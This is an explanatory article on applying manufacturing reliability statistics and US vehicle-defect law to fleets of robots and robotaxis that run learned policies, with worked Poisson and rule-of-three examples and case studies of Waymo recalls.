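# Monitoring Fleets of Robots That Run Learned Policies with Manufacturing Reliability Methods

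## Learned robot policies, fleets and the statistics of rare events

A learned policy is a control program, usually a neural network trained on data, that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. A fleet is all the robots in service that run the same policy, or versions of it. Robots that share a policy share its weaknesses. A mistake that a robot makes on average once in a hundred years of work will probably never appear in testing, but a fleet of five thousand will make it about once a week.

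Makers of ordinary products have long had a similar problem. A bad batch of tyres at first harms only a few customers, who live far apart. Over the past century, statisticians, engineers and regulators have developed ways to notice such a pattern, find its source and get the product fixed. Applying these methods to robots that run learned policies is still new, and most of the public record comes from robotaxis, driverless cars that now carry paying passengers in several cities.

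### How a learned policy differs from written code

In hand-written control code, an engineer writes explicit rules, such as braking when the gap to the car ahead is shorter than the stopping distance. Anyone on the team can read and question that rule, and test the program on either side of the threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the approach that has given the best results so far in robot manipulation. People demonstrate a task, and training adjusts a deep neural network until it maps camera images and other observations to control targets, such as the next position of an arm, much as the demonstrators did. The resulting policy is encoded in millions of numerical weights rather than readable rules, so the practical way to find out what the robot will do in a given situation is to put it in that situation or a simulation of it.

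The same policy can also act differently in two situations that look identical to a person. Some policies choose their actions partly at random. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to make robot arms fold a towel and hang up a mug, among other tasks. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of movements, so two runs from the same camera image can produce different movements. Sensors add noise too. No two frames of a still scene have exactly the same pixel values, and where the network's output changes steeply with its input, a tiny difference can change the robot's action. Delays also alter the input, since a frame that arrives thirty milliseconds late shows a walking pedestrian about four centimetres from their current position. Because each action changes what the robot sees next, small differences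 can grow. Agia lists such compounding errors among the main problems of deployed learned policies, along with "distribution shift", meaning conditions unlike those in the training data.

Hand-written programs also have to cope with noisy sensors and late frames, so this is partly a difference of degree, but it changes what an engineer can expect from a replay. In their trials of a failure detector, Yu and colleagues carefully aligned the robot's starting pose and the scene in each stage, yet some runs succeeded and others failed. An engineer who recreates the conditions of a failure may well see the robot succeed. Many failures of a learned policy are therefore better described as having a probability in a certain kind of situation than as bugs that appear whenever a condition holds.

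The policy also changes often. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes how it revises its policy in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). An automated reviewer, the Critic, flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, trains on them, tests the result in simulation and deploys it once Waymo has found no unreasonable risk through its safety process. Each cycle can produce a new release, meaning one version of the policy and its surrounding software as deployed to the fleet.

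### The fleets of late 2026

Waymo's fleet is the best documented. It had about 4,000 cars in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Six weeks later the company recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently every car it had (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). By August the cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver and were adding millions more each week, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla's robotaxis have driven far fewer driverless miles. A Chinese report on the company's third-quarter results gives nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or about 2 million miles, by the end of September, most of them from the preceding three months (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*).

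Most of a Waymo robotaxi's driving is learned. One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder then turns their outputs into a path for the car; *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists "driving actions" among the decoder's outputs. A separate validation layer, which also uses AI, checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further, with "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale.

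Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's commercial cars, like Tesla's, run a model trained end to end, and Waymo's own description of its training is consistent with this. The two systems differ in the software around the model. A Waymo car follows an unsafe path only if the learned planner produces it and the validation layer fails to reject it. A change to either can alter the failure rate, so for monitoring purposes a release includes both.

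Driver-assistance cars form a much larger fleet. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but a human driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions for the third quarter of 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, points out that this figure includes owners who paid once, some of them years ago. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), estimated that 3,203,754 Teslas were equipped with the system. Neither figure measures how far people drive with FSD switched on. The cars also do not all run the same software. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes a "v14 lite" that distils the driving behaviour of cars with the newer AI4 computer into a form that the older AI3 computer can run. The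 two versions may share many weaknesses, but it is not safe to assume that they share all of them.

Warehouses hold the most robots. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, with the fleet spread over more than 300 sites. It also announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements and improves their travel time by 10%. Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon Robotics, compared DeepFleet to a city's traffic management system (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). DeepFleet applies learning to routes, which does not show that a learned policy controls each robot's wheels or grippers. Still, a fault in such a coordinator could affect many robots at once, even if each robot's own controller were sound.

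Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone from a Chinese industry alliance. Another Chinese industry report puts China's shipments above 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) in the Global Times. A failure rate calculated from these totals could be off by a factor of two, even before accounting for how many of the shipped robots are in use.

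Most humanoid robots are shipped for uses other than factory or household work. A Chinese-language summary of Counterpoint's figures by 杨 (2026), *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, attributes over 60% of shipments to entertainment, research, education and data collection, about 19% to guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. It mentions homes only briefly, in connection with a consumer brand for companionship and educational play. The evidence on learned control is just as patchy. The Chinese maker Galbot is developing vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, for industrial work. Tesla plans to use the first builds of its Optimus humanoid to collect training data. However, a robot that performs a rehearsed dance may use learning for little besides balance.

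### Exposure, rate and the Poisson model

A failure is an event in which a robot does not do what is required of it. To judge whether a number of failures is high, an analyst needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of operation in which such a failure could have occurred. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. The right unit of exposure depends on the type of failure. Miles work for collisions in general, but a car can wrongly enter a closed freeway lane only when it encounters one, so miles driven on city streets do not count toward that exposure. Encounters with closed freeway lanes would be a better unit, though they are harder to count than miles.

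Even with a steady rate, the count jumps about from week to week. The usual model for this is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that failures occur independently of one another and that the rate stays constant. If m is the expected number of failures (the rate times the exposure), the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

Suppose a fleet averages 0.5 failures of a given kind per week. The probability of a week with no failures is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, the probability of one failure is 0.30, and the probability of two or more is 0.09. If a bad release doubles the average to one per week, the probability of a week with no failures is still 0.37, so a first week without failures after the update is weak evidence that the failure rate hasn't risen.

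In a fleet of 4,000 cars, 0.5 failures a week is one failure per car in about 150 years of service. A test fleet of twenty such cars would probably run for a year without a failure, since the expected number is 0.13 and the chance of seeing none is 88%. If the fleet grew to 20,000 cars, each driving as much as before, the average would rise to 2.5 failures a week and the chance of a week with none would fall from 61% to 8%, even though the policy was just as good. A rising count therefore means little until it is divided by exposure.

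Real incidents often fit the Poisson model badly. Rivers reports that in one of its November recalls, Waymo listed eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, then three more on November 9. At the earlier rate, the model gives a probability of about 0.0014 for three or more incidents on any one named day. That figure exaggerates how unusual November 9 was, because the day was picked out after the fact, but the chance of at least one such day in forty is still only about 6%. More likely, the three incidents had something in common, such as the same roadworks, or the cars were meeting more closed lanes than before.

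### Detect, attribute, recall

Monitoring a fleet of this kind involves three tasks. The first is to detect that a failure is happening more often than it should. The second is to attribute the excess to a cause, which might be a new release, a dirty sensor, a type of junction or simply more driving. The third, if the product is at fault, is to recall it, which for a learned policy usually means changing the software or restricting where the robots may go, then checking that the change worked.

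Factory process control is strong at detection. It goes back to Walter Shewhart's work at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. Shewhart plotted measurements from a production line in order of time, with limits calculated from the line's ordinary variation, its baseline. When a point fell beyond the limits, staff looked for a cause outside the normal working of the process. Warranty analysis helps more with attribution. A manufacturer knows when it built each unit and when the repair claims came in, so it can compare production batches at the same age and see whether one is failing early. The operator of a robot fleet could compare software releases in the same way.

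Government defect investigations rely more on examining individual incidents than on statistics, and they can lead to a recall. In October 2024 NHTSA began to examine crashes of Teslas using FSD in sun glare, fog and other poor visibility, prompted by crash reports that companies must file under one of its orders. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) dates the end of that first stage to March 2026. The agency then opened an engineering analysis, a deeper inquiry, into the same problem. The analysis began with nine crashes, one of them fatal, among about 3.2 million cars. Nine crashes are too few for any calculation to establish much by itself, so investigators have to work out what the system did in each one. Those findings alone do not settle whether the system has a defect in the legal sense.

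### What is in use and what is only proposed

No published account describes the whole toolkit in use on a robot fleet, though parts of it are documented practice. Waymo's Critic software reviews the fleet's driving, and the results feed into later releases, but neither of Waymo's two accounts gives the Critic's rate of missed failures or false alarms. Investigations and recalls of driving software are public. In the November recalls, according to Rivers, Waymo had dealt with one of the two problems in software before it filed the notice and was still working on a remedy for the other.

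Other parts of a fleet monitoring system exist in the laboratory. Yu and colleagues built a runtime detector that calls a human operator when a robot seems to be failing. It reached nearly 95% accuracy on four tasks, in rounds of 30 trials. Agia traces successes and failures back to the training demonstrations that influenced them. Both methods are useful for a robot arm on a bench, but an operator can't use either result to estimate how many false alarms to expect from ten thousand robots in a year.

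Manufacturers have used control charts and warranty analysis for decades on factory processes and ordinary products. Applying these methods to releases of a learned policy is still mostly a proposal, and worked examples, like the fleet with half a failure a week, tend to use invented numbers. Robotaxi operators have enough mileage to replace those numbers with real ones, but for humanoids there is not yet a reliable public count of the robots in service.

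## When a learned behaviour counts as a defect

An operator that finds its robots repeating a mistake has to decide whether the mistake is a defect. US vehicle law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles that have a safety defect. That law covers only motor vehicles and their equipment, not warehouse arms or household humanoids. But judges applying it have considered for fifty years how often and how badly a product may fail before it counts as defective, and any robot maker faces the same question.

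### Failure, fault, hazard, nonconformity, defect

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected the water and slowed down but kept going, and the flood carried it into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*.

Driving into the water was a failure. The fault is whatever in the system caused it. It might lie in the learned planner, in the validation layer that should have blocked the path, or in how the two interact. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, here a car heading for deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit.

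A nonconformity is a departure from a written requirement. For US vehicles, the most important requirements are the federal motor vehicle safety standards, and lawyers call a breach of one a noncompliance. A maker must recall vehicles for a noncompliance or for a safety defect, and NHTSA (2016) treats these as separate duties in its enforcement guidance on automated technology. Waymo's recall notice for the flood cites no federal standard, so the only basis for the recall is a defect, a property of the product that makes failures possible or likely.

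Failures and defects do not always occur together. If a child runs into the road so late that no driver or machine could stop, a collision is not evidence of a defect. A policy can also have a serious defect for months before any car encounters the situation that triggers it.

### A defect in every copy

In a factory, a defective unit is usually one that departs from its design. General Motors once sold carburetors in which a small metal plug sealed a hole in the fuel inlet. Workers had inserted some of the plugs badly, and if one came loose, petrol could spill into the engine compartment. Other carburetors of the same design were sound, so an inspector could have estimated the defective share from a sample.

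A learned policy does not vary in this way, because copying a file of weights reproduces it exactly. Either every robot running a release has the defect or none does. Accordingly, Waymo entered 100% as the estimated percentage of units with the defect on its recall forms, both for the flood problem, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and for an earlier problem with school buses, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The figure is the share of cars that had the weakness, whether or not it had caused an incident. Only one of the 3,791 cars in the flood recall had gone into the water by the time Waymo decided on the recall.

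The cars are less uniform than their software. Sensors get dirty, and the flood recall covered two generations of Waymo's driving system. Where a car may drive also matters, because a policy that handles floods badly is much less dangerous in a fleet that avoids them. Waymo described the recalled product as the driving system before the "operational changes" of April 20, which consisted of new weather restrictions and new map data. Those changes could be made without altering the learned policy. Waymo still owed a permanent remedy, but its wording fits the useful idea that these defects belong to a release together with its operating domain, meaning the places and conditions in which the robot may work.

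Exact copying also removes an argument that has helped carmakers in court. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), Judge Harold Leventhal, writing separately, distinguished the occasional "lemon", which is part of the ordinary danger of driving, from a systematic defect in a whole class of cars. In a later case of the same name, Starr (1988) ruled for the company because the government had not shown a class-wide defect in the brakes of GM's 1980 X-cars. If the problem lies in a learned policy, the maker can hardly claim that only a few units have it, but can still argue that the failures are too rare or too mild to count.

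### How many failures are enough

A safety defect under the Safety Act of 1966 has two elements. First, there must be a defect, which the Act defines circularly as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". Second, the defect must relate to motor vehicle safety, which in practice means that it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident.

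The leading case on the first requirement is *Wheels*. GM fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years with 810,000 three-piece wheels, some of which broke. GM blamed owners who had overloaded the trucks, often with large campers. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. Its statistician projected that it could have documented 1,503 failures by contacting every owner known to have reported one.

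Leventhal (1975), writing for the appeals court in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, held that a vehicle or component has a defect if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal ...". Normal operation includes misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, such as some overloading, but failures from ordinary age and wear do not count. The court therefore rejected both the trial judge's ruling that a large number of failures proves a defect, whatever caused them, and GM's argument that only failures in trucks used within the specified limits should count. For a part meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government can make its initial case from the number of failures, without explaining them. The maker can then try to prove that gross, unforeseeable abuse was responsible. GM had not yet had a trial on that defence, so the court sent the case back.

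In a footnote, Leventhal explained that a "significant" number of failures must be more than trivial but need not be a substantial percentage of the units. Courts should consider the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable components and how important the part is to safe driving. The projected failures came to about one in 540 wheels. The judges did not set this or any other rate as the minimum, because GM had never denied that a significant number of wheels failed.

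Some of this test carries over easily to a learned policy. Normal operation for a robotaxi surely includes rain, roadworks and badly parked vans. The exception for wear barely applies to a file of weights, though it could matter for a worn sensor. The abuse defence is of little use to a company like Waymo, which owns and operates its cars, but matters more for supervised driver-assistance systems like Tesla's. Even for those systems, NHTSA expects makers to guard against foreseeable distraction, and warns that a system that does not account for an inattentive driver may pose an unreasonable risk.

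### Software that has not failed yet

In its 2016 guidance, NHTSA extends the older law to software by treating programs, data and later updates as motor vehicle equipment. It also says that its powers apply fully to self-driving vehicles. The agency relies on the performance record, as in *Wheels*, when the cause of a failure is unknown. It does not need a record if the cause is known, so it considers that software can have a defect even if it has never failed on the road. The guidance does not have the force of law, and a court could disagree.

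It is fairly clear what knowing the cause would mean for hand-written code. An engineer finds the faulty line, such as one that subtracts where it should add, and can work out when the program will go wrong. If the code is a learned policy instead, engineers may know that the car often drives on when it sees water at dusk without knowing which weights are responsible or why. NHTSA did not discuss learned policies separately in 2016, and it is unclear whether this knowledge would count as knowing the cause.

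Testing may offer a way around the problem. In his separate 1977 opinion, Leventhal wrote that a systematic defect could be revealed by an unusually high rate of failures on the road, or by tests showing that failure is likely in normal circumstances. Simulator runs could serve as such tests for a policy if the simulator is realistic enough. The opinion was a partial dissent, so it is not binding, but tests had helped to establish the defect in that case, in which a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs broke from metal fatigue.

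### One error in ten million tasks

Suppose a delivery robot's policy makes a dangerous error, such as rolling into the path of a cyclist, once in ten million tasks, and that each street crossing counts as a task. If the robot makes 1,000 crossings a day, it makes about 1.8 million in five years. (These numbers are invented.) The expected number of errors per robot is 0.18, and under the Poisson model the chance that a given robot makes at least one is about one in six. That is roughly a hundred times the projected failure rate per unit of the GM wheels. Because an error can be rare per task but common per unit, anyone who calls an error rare should say which rate they mean.

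Courts have also found dangerous failures to be an unreasonable risk even when few injuries were expected. GM admitted that its carburetors had a defect but argued that the risk was small. At least 665 engine fires had been reported by then, and a company analyst predicted at most three further injuries. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Wright (1977) wrote for the appeals court that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonably large in such a case. In the Cadillac case, GM's expert predicted two injuries and a less than 1% chance of a single death among some 40,000 cars still on the road. The D.C. Circuit still found an unreasonable risk, because the part had failed while people were driving and left them unable to steer.

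A dangerous error of a learned policy is not necessarily a defect. *Wheels* also holds that makers do not have to build vehicles that never fail, and Wright took care to reconcile the carburetor ruling with this. The carburetors had not met GM's own assembly standards from the start, whereas tyres wear out however well a company makes them. The residual errors of a learned policy fit neither description well, because they come from neither faulty assembly nor wear.

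One way to decide whether a learned behaviour is a defect is to check whether the failures have something in common. Suppose a delivery robot fails in one in ten million tasks. If the failures are scattered over unrelated situations, they look like the remaining imperfection of a good product. But if they all happen at crossings with a two-way cycle lane, which the robot meets once in 100,000 tasks, then it fails at one in a hundred of those crossings. The maker can describe this systematic weakness, and can retrain for it or keep the robots away from those crossings. This test is a proposal, though it is close to Leventhal's distinction between lemons and systematic defects.

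### An illegal act that hurt nobody

Whether a policy breaks traffic law doesn't settle whether it has a defect. A robotaxi that crosses a solid line to get around a stopped lorry may be acting illegally but sensibly, and a car that obeys every rule can still drive too fast past a crowd of children. Breaking a traffic law is also different from a noncompliance under the Safety Act, because the federal standards concern the vehicle, while traffic law concerns what a driver does with it.

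Breaking a traffic law can still be good evidence of a defect, even when nobody is hurt. Legislators often ban a manoeuvre because it risks injuring people, even though it usually causes no harm, and NHTSA can consider a risk unreasonable without a crash or an injury. Waymo has repeatedly recalled its driving system for behaviour that had hurt nobody. The school-bus recall involved 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents behind one of its November 2026 recalls, according to Rivers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard", citing repeated entries into construction zones where people were working.

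Waymo's description of a similar problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that a defect no longer has to be a broken part. Its cars might drive at speed into a freeway construction zone because they had failed to recognise it, or because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, every component could be working as built while the system as a whole gave too much weight to one danger and too little to another.

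### A failure seen once: the flooded-road recall

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo restricted the operation of every affected car at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, on April 24, its Safety Board decided on a recall. The notice to NHTSA covers 3,791 units of the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. In it, Waymo describes the defect in one sentence, saying that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may not be able to cross. Waymo listed only this event in the incident history and left the field for the cause blank.

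The recall began with the new restrictions as an interim remedy. In a letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to TTNews. Later that month, floodwater stranded another of its cars, in Atlanta. Waymo resumed passenger rides in San Antonio in September, after improving how its software detects floodwater and responds to weather alerts, according to CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

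In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco because several cars could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). These traffic jams do not show that the April defect persisted, because blocking a flooded street is a different failure from driving into a flood at speed.

One event may be enough to show a defect, even though *Wheels* refers to a significant number, but it is almost useless for estimating a rate. The car detected the water and still drove on, which rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that it had not seen the flood. Every other car in the fleet ran software with the same tendency. In the Cadillac case, the government relied partly on a driver who lost her steering in a slow turn, and Leventhal remarked that sometimes "even one instance verifies a general proposition".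 Generalizing from one unit to the rest is much safer with exact copies than it was with steel parts. But a learned policy can act differently in two nearly identical situations, so one failure proves only that the probability of failure is above zero, and it might be one in two or one in a thousand.

Severity also matters. NHTSA says it may treat a defect that causes a loss of vehicle control as safety-related in itself, no matter how few injuries are likely. Waymo named loss of control as the risk in its notice.

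However, the recall is weak evidence of what the law would have required. Waymo made the decision itself, and no court examined it. The recall was also unusually cheap because Waymo owned all the cars. It had no other owners to notify and no workshop visits to pay for, and the interim remedy was already in place. A carmaker facing three million repairs might have argued hard that one incident with one car in a flood did not prove a defect.

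### If the policy is safer than a human driver

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. Measuring such a difference is hard, but suppose it is real. One could then argue that the policy has no safety defect at all:

1. A flaw is a safety defect only if it creates an unreasonable risk.
2. Whether a risk is reasonable depends on the alternative, and the usual alternative to a robotaxi is a car with a human driver.
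3. Over the same miles on the same roads, the policy causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers do.
4. Putting the policy in place of human drivers therefore lowers the risk, and something that lowers the risk does not create an unreasonable one.
5. So the policy has no safety defect, even if it sometimes drives into a flood.

The argument has some legal support. Leventhal called for a "commonsense" balance of safety and cost, and courts compare failure rates with those of similar products. The argument also has practical support, because if the third premise is true, a recall that takes robotaxis off the road sends their passengers back to more dangerous cars.

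I think the trouble starts with the choice of human drivers as the only comparison.

The courts compared the Cadillac's steering part with the same part in neighbouring model years, for which GM had sold about a sixth as many replacements. Nobody asked whether the Cadillac as a whole was safer than the average car, and the steering would still have been faulty if it was. Similarly, a policy can handle floods badly even if it is excellent at avoiding collisions at junctions.

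A defender of the argument can reply that a learned policy cannot be repaired one part at a time, as a car can. Training it to be more careful in one situation may make it worse in another, so only its overall performance matters. This is a fair warning about remedies, since the school-bus problem first appeared with a software release that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. But it also suggests a better comparison, between the current policy and the best version that the maker could realistically deploy, side effects included. If that version avoids floods and is no worse elsewhere, the comparison with human drivers gives no reason to keep the current policy.

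Another objection is that an average can hide who bears the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers in a city would injure 100 people a year, two of them road workers, and that robotaxis doing the same driving would injure 20, ten of them road workers. Injuries fall by 80% overall, yet five times as many road workers get hurt, and they have not agreed to the exchange. The defender can point out that road workers also cross streets and ride in cars, so their total risk may still fall. That may be true, but the citywide average can't show it, so somebody has to check each group separately.

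The carburetor ruling supports a further objection, that an error can be unreasonable because it was avoidable, regardless of the average. Wright accepted that the drivers' chances might look "quite favorable" statistically, but still ordered GM to warn them. Applied without limit, this objection would make every release permanently defective, since engineers can always find another avoidable error in a learned policy. The factors that NHTSA weighs, including the likelihood, frequency and severity of the hazard, limit the objection. So does the burden of a remedy, which is low when a company can restrict its cars in a day and higher when a new release might cause new failures.

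In practice, both the company and the regulator look at particular behaviours. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on that recall, and still went ahead with it. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A low average crash rate would not answer that question, because it is about the car's conduct. Opening an investigation does not establish that there was a defect.

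Comparison with human drivers is more useful for choosing a remedy. If robotaxis are much safer than human drivers on most roads, grounding a whole fleet over one weakness could lead to more deaths, while a narrow restriction keeps most of the benefit. After the closed-lane incidents, Waymo stopped its freeway trips nationwide but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

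## How much operation it takes to measure a rare failure

Waymo's flood recall followed a single event, which was not enough to estimate how often its cars would drive into deep water. The rarer a failure is, the longer an operator has to run a robot to measure how often it happens. For the rarest failures, that can take longer than a release stays in service.

### No failures in N hours

Suppose a fleet runs one release for N hours without a failure of some kind. The failure rate may still be above zero, but it can't plausibly be very high. If the true rate is λ per hour, the expected number of failures is λN, and under the Poisson model the probability of seeing none is e^(−λN). Setting that probability to 5% gives

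e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = ln 20 ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/N

After N hours without a failure, 3/N is a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/N, N hours without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/N, because that probability also depends on how likely different rates were to begin with.

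The same reasoning works when there have been failures. After k failures, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of only 5%. The Poisson formula gives these values, to be divided by N:

| Failures observed | Expected failures at the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 6.30 |
| 3 | 7.75 |
| 5 | 10.51 |
| 10 | 16.96 |

An analyst who also wants a lower bound splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval. In an early comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million driverless miles, which is about three crashes. For three crashes, the interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77 expected crashes, or from 0.09 to 1.23 per million miles. Three crashes were enough to show that the cars' rate was below the human benchmark of 2.80, but far too few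 to measure that rate, because the top of the interval is fourteen times the bottom.

### A new release every thirty days

Suppose each robot in a fleet of 10,000 works 10 hours a day, and the operator wants to show that the robots injure someone at most once in 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, this requires 30 million hours without an injury. The fleet works 100,000 hours a day, so the test would take 300 days.

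The robots also have to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If they injure people at exactly the target rate of once in 10 million hours, the expected number of injuries in 300 days is three, and the chance of having none is 5%. If they are ten times safer, that chance is 74%. A single injury raises the requirement to 47.4 million hours, or 474 days.

If the operator deploys a new release every 30 days, each release collects 3 million hours. Even if no failures occur in that time, the data show only that the rate is below one per million hours. The bound assumes a single constant rate, and a new release may have a different one, so the count of hours starts again from zero. Ten releases in a row without a failure add up to 30 million hours, but they bound only the average rate, and the latest release could be the worst. To reach the target within a single release,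 the operator would need 100,000 robots, or would have to keep each release in service for 300 days without fixing any faults found in it.

Even a small change to a learned policy can be reason to discard earlier operating experience, because the change may affect unrelated behavior. With hand-written code, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to the charging routine has no effect on how the robot treats pedestrians. This is much harder with a retrained network, because it uses the same weights in many situations. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can worsen reliability. The only way they see to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

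### Ultra-reliable software and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Civil airliners are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies because the systems were so expensive. A robot operator may well have 10,000 robots, but they work among people, so a failure during the measurement could hurt someone.

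As a possible shortcut, they also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli assume that every input has the same small probability of causing a failure, independently of the others. In their model, the program always gets a particular input right or always gets it wrong, so the randomness comes from which inputs the outside world supplies. A learned policy that chooses its actions partly at random fits the same formula, as long as the overall probability of failure stays constant.

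Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, an observer who had no prior opinion about it would put the probability of another t hours without one at t₀/(t₀ + t). The program must therefore run for a billion hours without a failure before it has an even chance of running for a billion more. The result assumes a constant failure rate and testing that resembles real use. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Across 5,000 robots working around the clock, each fault that rare would cause an error about once a year.

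Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to cars for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They took the US rates for human drivers in 2013 as benchmarks and calculated how many miles driverless cars would need:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
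| Estimate a rate like this to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles again come from the rule of three. The second row is so much higher because estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, however long they take to occur. Kalra and Paddock assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, which would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, the smallest of the three figures for deaths. They treated the human rates as exactly known, though drivers leave many crashes unreported and the US death rate had fallen by more than a third since 1994. They also assumed that the cars, like the software in the 1993 work, would never change.

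### What prior evidence buys

The rule of three does not use anything the operator knew before deployment, such as simulator results or tests of the emergency brakes. Bayesian inference can. The analyst uses this knowledge to state how probable each possible failure rate is, then updates these probabilities, called the prior, with the operating record. But when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which hardly anyone can justify.

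Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suppose that an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, and has no firm view about the other 10%. Many priors fit this description. The assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. For a clean record, that prior puts the 90% exactly on the engineering goal ε, and the 10% at the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out, because clean miles are weakest evidence against a rate only just too high. The odds that the claim is true then grow as

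odds after n clean miles = odds before × e^((p − ε)n)

If an assessor is already 90% confident that the car is no deadlier than human drivers, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles without a fatality instead of 275 million, because those miles only have to roughly double the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

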